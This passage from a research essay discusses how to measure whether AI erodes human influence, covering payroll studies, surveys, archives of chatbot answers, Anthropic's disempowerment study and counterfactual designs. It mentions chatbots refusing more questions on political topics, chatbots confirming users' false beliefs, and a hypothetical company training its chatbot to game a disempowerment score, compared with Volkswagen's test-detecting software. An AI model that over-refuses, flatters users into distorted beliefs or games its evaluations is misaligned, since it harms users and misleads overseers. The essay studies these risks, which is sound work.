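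Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that affect hiring, for example because they are already trying to cut costs. The best comparison would be between similar firms, or offices of one firm, that received the same tool at different times for reasons unrelated to their staffing plans.

Researchers also need records from every employer, with each worker's age and occupation, to check whether young people have moved to firms outside ADP's sample, such as new businesses. In ADP's data alone, those moves could look like job losses.

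More evidence will come with time, as the Stanford team now updates its figures every month. If the gap keeps widening well after 2027, a hiring slump that began in 2022 will be a poor explanation. A recovery in exposed entry-level jobs while AI use keeps rising would be evidence against an effect of AI. CEPS's *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program* plans a European version of the study with payroll data from 2021 to 2025. Those data will allow a direct comparison with the United States, but they cover less than two years before ChatGPT, too little to show how much the gap normally varies.

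## Records and counterfactual models that could be built for AI

The payroll study of young workers has a short baseline and no record of which employers use AI. Most claims about people losing influence rest on even less data, because hardly anyone measured the relevant quantities before chatbots became common. A few groups have since begun keeping records, and researchers can still set up comparisons between people or places with more AI and those with less.

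### Surveys every two months

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs a survey designed to ask the same questions about AI for years. Every two months, it asks how far AI has spread, how much people trust it and what they think of its effects (Jackson, *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*). Some questions are relevant to disempowerment, such as whether employers expect staff to use AI and whether AI agents act without human oversight.

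The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% of participants in 2025 agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* adds that agreement rose slightly with each of three survey rounds between March and August. Each round covers about 1,000 people.

A slight rise is weak evidence of a trend. If 37% of 1,000 respondents agree, the standard error is about 1.5 points for one survey round and 2.2 points for the difference between two, so two rounds must differ by more than 4 points to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if opinion had not changed, three rounds would come out in rising order one time in six.

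The sample is a bigger problem. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the 2025 data, 75% of employees said they were expected to use AI at least weekly. Brookings' *Counting AI* reports that about 26% of US workers in a large Gallup panel used AI daily or often during the week in late 2025. The questions and countries differ, but such a wide gap suggests that the survey reaches unusually heavy users of AI. The trend would still be usable if this bias stayed constant, but a change in the mix of people on Prolific could shift the answers even if public opinion stayed the same.

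The wording of questions also matters. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and found the survey designs prone to Western assumptions about ethics and society. A survey of perceptions can't show whether someone who trusts a chatbot has lost influence or found good advice.

### Archiving what chatbots tell people

Researchers cannot now find out how a commercial chatbot would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Metaxa and Engler (2026) therefore propose that researchers put the same questions to many chatbots every day or week and archive the answers.

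Their own system, AI Watchman, queries models about hundreds of social topics each week. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 appeared to start refusing more questions related to Israel. A month later, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 appeared to refuse more questions about abortion, then returned to its earlier rate within a week.

Chatbots answer the same question differently each time, so Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. If a chatbot refuses a question 20% of the time, asking it 20 times measures that rate with a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise to 50% but not to 30%. Putting 300 questions to five chatbots 20 times a week takes about 1.6 million queries a year.

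Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Checking 300 topics for one chatbot every week means 15,600 tests a year, about 780 of which would look significant by chance at the 5% level. A false alarm would look like a spike that vanishes after a week, so interpreting the abortion result requires an estimate of how often such spikes occur without any news event. Metaxa and Engler accept that their examples do not prove a cause.

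Operators at Mauna Loa also check their analyser against reference gases. AI researchers could run a similar check by regularly putting the same questions to a downloaded model whose files never change. If the model's measured refusal rate shifted, the fault would lie in the monitoring system.

Like the carbon dioxide record, this archive would measure a possible cause. It would show what chatbots tell people, but not whether anyone believes them. It would also miss part of the cause, because chatbots increasingly tailor answers using stored information about each user, and a monitoring account lacks an ordinary user's history. But the archive would make later studies of the effects possible, and the proposal is worth funding soon because weeks that go unrecorded can't be recovered.

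### Signs of disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, looks more directly at effects on people. The team defines someone as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

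A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the team mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe if a chatbot confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them. The potential for distorted actions is severe if a user hands over many decisions in different parts of life to the chatbot.

The researchers used AI models to screen and grade 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of a mental health crisis. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

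The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because many people would never return to tell the chatbot about their regret.

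Grading errors could instead make the rates too high. More than 95% of the AI grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can decide whether a conversation counts as "moderate". Rates of rare events are especially sensitive to mistakes. If the grader wrongly marked 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues present the results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

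### Why nobody can attribute the rising trend

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team could not use them to track changes. The team instead analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025.

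The increase built up over several months, whereas the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the increase should, on its own, have produced a sudden step. Users also brought more personal topics to Claude, but this explains only part of the rise because the rates also went up within those topics.

Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment with repeated chatbot sessions, found that participants in every group felt closer to the chatbot over time and volunteered more information about themselves. If the same happened with Claude, signs of vulnerability would have become more common in transcripts even if users' lives had not changed.

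A change in who gives ratings could also produce the trend. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 show disempowerment and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 150, users rate only 750 conversations, and the share showing disempowerment rises from 5% to 6.7% even though the number is still 50.

Anthropic could rule out several of these explanations. It could grade a random sample of all conversations each month and keep the totals after deleting the text. Regrading the same old batch each month would show whether the grader had changed. It could also give each new model to a random half of users for a few weeks before releasing it to the rest. The December 2025 sample could be the first in this series. The team has published its grading instructions, so other companies could start their own series.

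### Choosing what to measure

Many proposed indicators measure how much people use AI. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that these indicators do not distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer who has AI write all their code may be able to build more of what they want.

The post suggests testing whether people who supervise AI rubber-stamp its decisions, by sending them faulty decisions they should reject. Suppose an agency plants 200 errors a year in its officials' work. If the share they catch falls from 80% to 60%, the drop is more than four times its standard error. The share caught is a good indicator because it measures control directly, and an agency could start tracking it before adopting AI by planting errors in the work of junior staff. The test would miss some failures, though. A comment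 on the post points out that an official may notice a mistake but stay silent for fear of liability.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes tracking who belongs to the *decisive coalitions*, the groups that can settle a decision if they agree. On a committee of five where three votes win, there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems hold two seats, all ten groups still include a person. If they hold three, one group consists only of AI, which the people cannot block. The count is simple to repeat each year, but it works best where the rules give each member a vote. If AI drafts the options and five people vote on them, the count stays the same even though people may have lost influence.

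More general definitions of power also have problems. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) criticises a measure that scores people by the rewards they can expect if they act as well as possible. Someone who gets large rewards whatever they do would score highly while controlling nothing.

### What survives from before 2022

Many economic records survive. Payroll and tax records go back decades, and Brookings describes a US survey that asked 850,000 firms about AI in 2018. Fewer than 6% used AI regularly, but those firms were larger than average and employed about 18% of workers.

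For the state, researchers have voting records, opinion polls and expert ratings. The Steady State's *Indicators Of Authoritarian Drift* describes V-Dem, which has more than 450 indicators of democracy, and Freedom House, which scores nearly 200 countries each year. A decline in these ratings would not by itself show that AI was the cause, since democracies were weakening in many places before chatbots arrived. For culture, researchers have dated books, articles and posts, which gave the studies of scientific writing a baseline.

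There are far fewer records of private behaviour. Few people wrote down how they used to choose a doctor, settle an argument or draft a difficult message. The largest public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, WildChat, has about 1.04 million transcripts. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives their dates as April 2023 to May 2024, so the collection misses the first months of ChatGPT and everything after May 2024.

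Records that start late can miss the main change. Ipsos (2026), which surveys 32 countries every year, found that attitudes to AI shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 rounds and have changed little since. Someone who began surveying in 2025 would see little change and might conclude that ChatGPT had no effect on opinion.

Researchers can still measure some baselines before they disappear. In workplaces and schools that have barely adopted AI, they could test how well people write, judge evidence or make decisions without it. These late baselines would be better than none, although they would describe 2026 rather than 2021 and the people tested might differ from early adopters.

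### How long a test would take

A simple calculation shows how long a new record needs to run. Suppose an indicator has yearly noise of 2 points, and AI pushes it down by 0.5 points a year. Analysts fit a straight line to n yearly values. If the years are independent, the signal-to-noise ratio of the slope is

R = (0.5 / 2) × √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

The square root measures how widely the years spread around the middle of the record, so it grows quickly as the record lengthens. The ratio for the expected trend is 1.94 after nine years and 2.27 after ten, so it passes 1.96 after about ten years. A record that began in 2026 would reach that point in 2035.

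If each year's value has a correlation of 0.6 with the next, the rule for persistent noise roughly doubles the standard error, and the wait becomes about 15 years. The rule tends to overestimate the standard error for short records, and an exact calculation gives about 12 years. But the exact calculation requires knowing the correlation, which analysts would have to estimate from the same few values, so it is safer to plan for 15.

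A study that runs just long enough for the estimated trend to reach the threshold on average still has about a 50% chance of missing the trend. It has to run longer to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

| | Independent years | Correlation of 0.6 (cautious rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of detection | 10 years | 15 years |
| 80% chance of detection | 12 years | 19 years |
| 50% chance, with noise halved to 1 point | 6 years | 10 years |

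Researchers can shorten the wait by reducing the noise. In a survey of 1,000 people, sampling error makes up about 1.5 of the 2 points. Surveying 4,000 people would cut the total noise to about 1.5 points and the wait from ten years to eight. Surveying 1,000 new people every two months would also reduce sampling error, because the errors in separate rounds are independent. Neither change would reduce the real ups and downs of public opinion.

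### Four substitutes for a world without AI

To attribute a change to AI, researchers need a long record and a counterfactual. They could get the counterfactual from experiments, simulations, groups that use little AI, or places that adopt AI at different times.

| Source of the comparison | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered adoption | Effects on offices, firms or towns over a few years | Ends when everyone has adopted |
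| Randomised access | Effects on individuals over weeks or months | Heavy users refuse to go without |
| Low-adoption groups | Slow effects on regions or industries | They differ in other ways and still feel AI's effects |
| Simulated societies | Planning studies and exploring dangerous cases | Results depend on the assumptions |

Suppose a government gives half of its benefit offices an AI tool in 2027 and the other half in 2028. In the early offices, the share of planted errors that officials catch falls from 80% to 68%. In the late offices, which do not yet have the tool, it falls from 79% to 77%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 10 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If managers choose when to adopt, the early offices may also be cutting staff, so the government should choose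 the order at random.

Randomised trials on individuals have become harder to run. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI, runs trials in which experienced programmers may use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and not on others. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second study began that August. Among programmers who returned from the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the second result unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

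A study of influence would have the same problem, since the people who depend most on AI would be the least willing to give it up. Researchers could instead compare two kinds of AI, such as a chatbot that recommends a decision and one that helps users work out their own. More people would agree to take part, but the result would apply only to the choice between those designs, not to AI as a whole.

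Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that trials also typically last only weeks, that participants drop out of longer ones, and that people may use a chatbot differently if they know researchers are recording them.

Even a perfect trial that randomised individuals' access to AI would miss effects that reach everyone. If AI weakened all workers' bargaining power by the same amount, those with and without access would lose equally, and the trial would show no effect. To detect the loss, researchers would have to randomise whole towns, industries or public agencies, and some effects would still spread beyond them.

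Groups that use little AI can sometimes serve as a comparison. Brookings reports that in late 2025 more than 35% of firms in the US information sector used AI, compared with 10 to 15% in manufacturing and retail. Economists often combine several untreated places into a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix that closely matched the affected place before the change. They then repeat the calculation for each untreated place, where the true effect should be zero. This is the closest equivalent social researchers have to a climate control run. If the gap between the affected place and its synthetic control is larger than the gap for every one of 20 comparison places, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 21.

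Simulations are the most tempting substitute because researchers can remove AI from them entirely. Some teams now use language models to play chatbot users, so they can study harmful conversations without exposing anyone to harm. *Long-term Measurements* warns that simulated conversations become unrealistic over long periods, that simulated people can reflect stereotypes, and that the method cannot reveal risks absent from the training data.

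Testing a simulated society on past events is also difficult. A language model's training data already describes how people responded to social media, so a correct prediction of that response may only show memorization. Simulations can help researchers choose indicators and plan sample sizes, but they can't currently provide a believable account of how the 2020s would have gone without AI.

### Where the climate comparison fails

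Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light the same way now as it did in 1860, so Santer's team could use modern models to predict a nineteenth-century signal. No comparable law keeps a government's response to its citizens constant. In the research on oil states, oil's political effect appeared only after governments took over most of the profits in the 1970s. Predictions about AI should therefore state the conditions they depend on.

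Society has also never had a steady state like the one in a climate control run, so researchers have to project a moving trend. Such projections become less accurate the further ahead they go, as Lee found with Korean abstracts. Tests on earlier years show how much an indicator usually varies, but only for the kinds of disruption those years contained.

Unlike the atmosphere, people and companies react to measurement. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. An AI company under pressure to improve its disempowerment score could train its chatbot to end all advice by telling users that the decision is theirs. The score might improve while people kept following the advice. A company that trains its models to win approval might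 also make the problem worse, because users in Sharma's data rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average.

The article recommends using several measures at once and giving each an expiry date. Several measures are harder to game than one, but expiry dates conflict with the need for long records, since an indicator that changes every three years cannot provide a ten-year record. Researchers could reduce the conflict by running the old and new versions together for a year or two, as observers do when they replace an instrument. They could also keep some indicators out of company targets.

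AI companies hold most of the data, whereas Keeling could measure the air without an oil company's permission. Metaxa and Engler point out that social media companies repeatedly restricted researchers' access to data, and they expect AI companies to face similar incentives. Brookings suggests that AI providers report total use by industry and region, without personal details. This would at least partly fill the gap in the payroll study, but it would record only how much people use AI. A court order or a law could require more, but outside researchers should probably receive totals rather than transcripts because conversations contain so much private information.

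### What AI researchers have that climate scientists lacked

Climate scientists have only one Earth to study, but AI reaches thousands of towns, firms and agencies at different times, which can make a test much faster. In the planning example, the test took about ten years with a single national indicator. Suppose instead that researchers measure the same indicator in 100 towns, each with independent yearly noise of 2 points, and that 50 towns chosen at random get an AI system three years before the others. The effect is again 0.5 points a year.

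The change in one town between two years has typical noise of 2.8 points (2 × √2). The difference between the average changes of two groups of 50 towns has a standard error of 2.8 × √(2/50) = 0.57. After three years the effect is 1.5 points, or 2.7 times the standard error. National events such as a recession largely cancel out if they affect both groups alike.

This comparison is fast, but it measures only the local system's effect on its own town, so it would miss a loss of influence over the national government or the culture that all 100 towns share. If the towns also used the same few chatbots before the study, both groups would already show part of the effect.

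The other large advantage is that researchers can run real experiments. For example, an agency can randomly choose which offices get an AI tool first. If the result matches a pattern that theory predicted, it can support the claim that the same mechanism operates nationally, but it can't show how large the national effect will be.

AI systems also leave unusually detailed logs. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) proposes following AI agents as epidemiologists follow groups of people. It treats the underlying model as an agent's genes, the work it has done as its age, and its habits as exposures that might lead to harm later. Researchers could use such logs to see when agents stopped asking for approval, and whether mistakes followed. To learn whether people lost control, they would also have to follow the staff who supervise the agents, and check periodically whether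 those staff could still do the work themselves or overrule the system.
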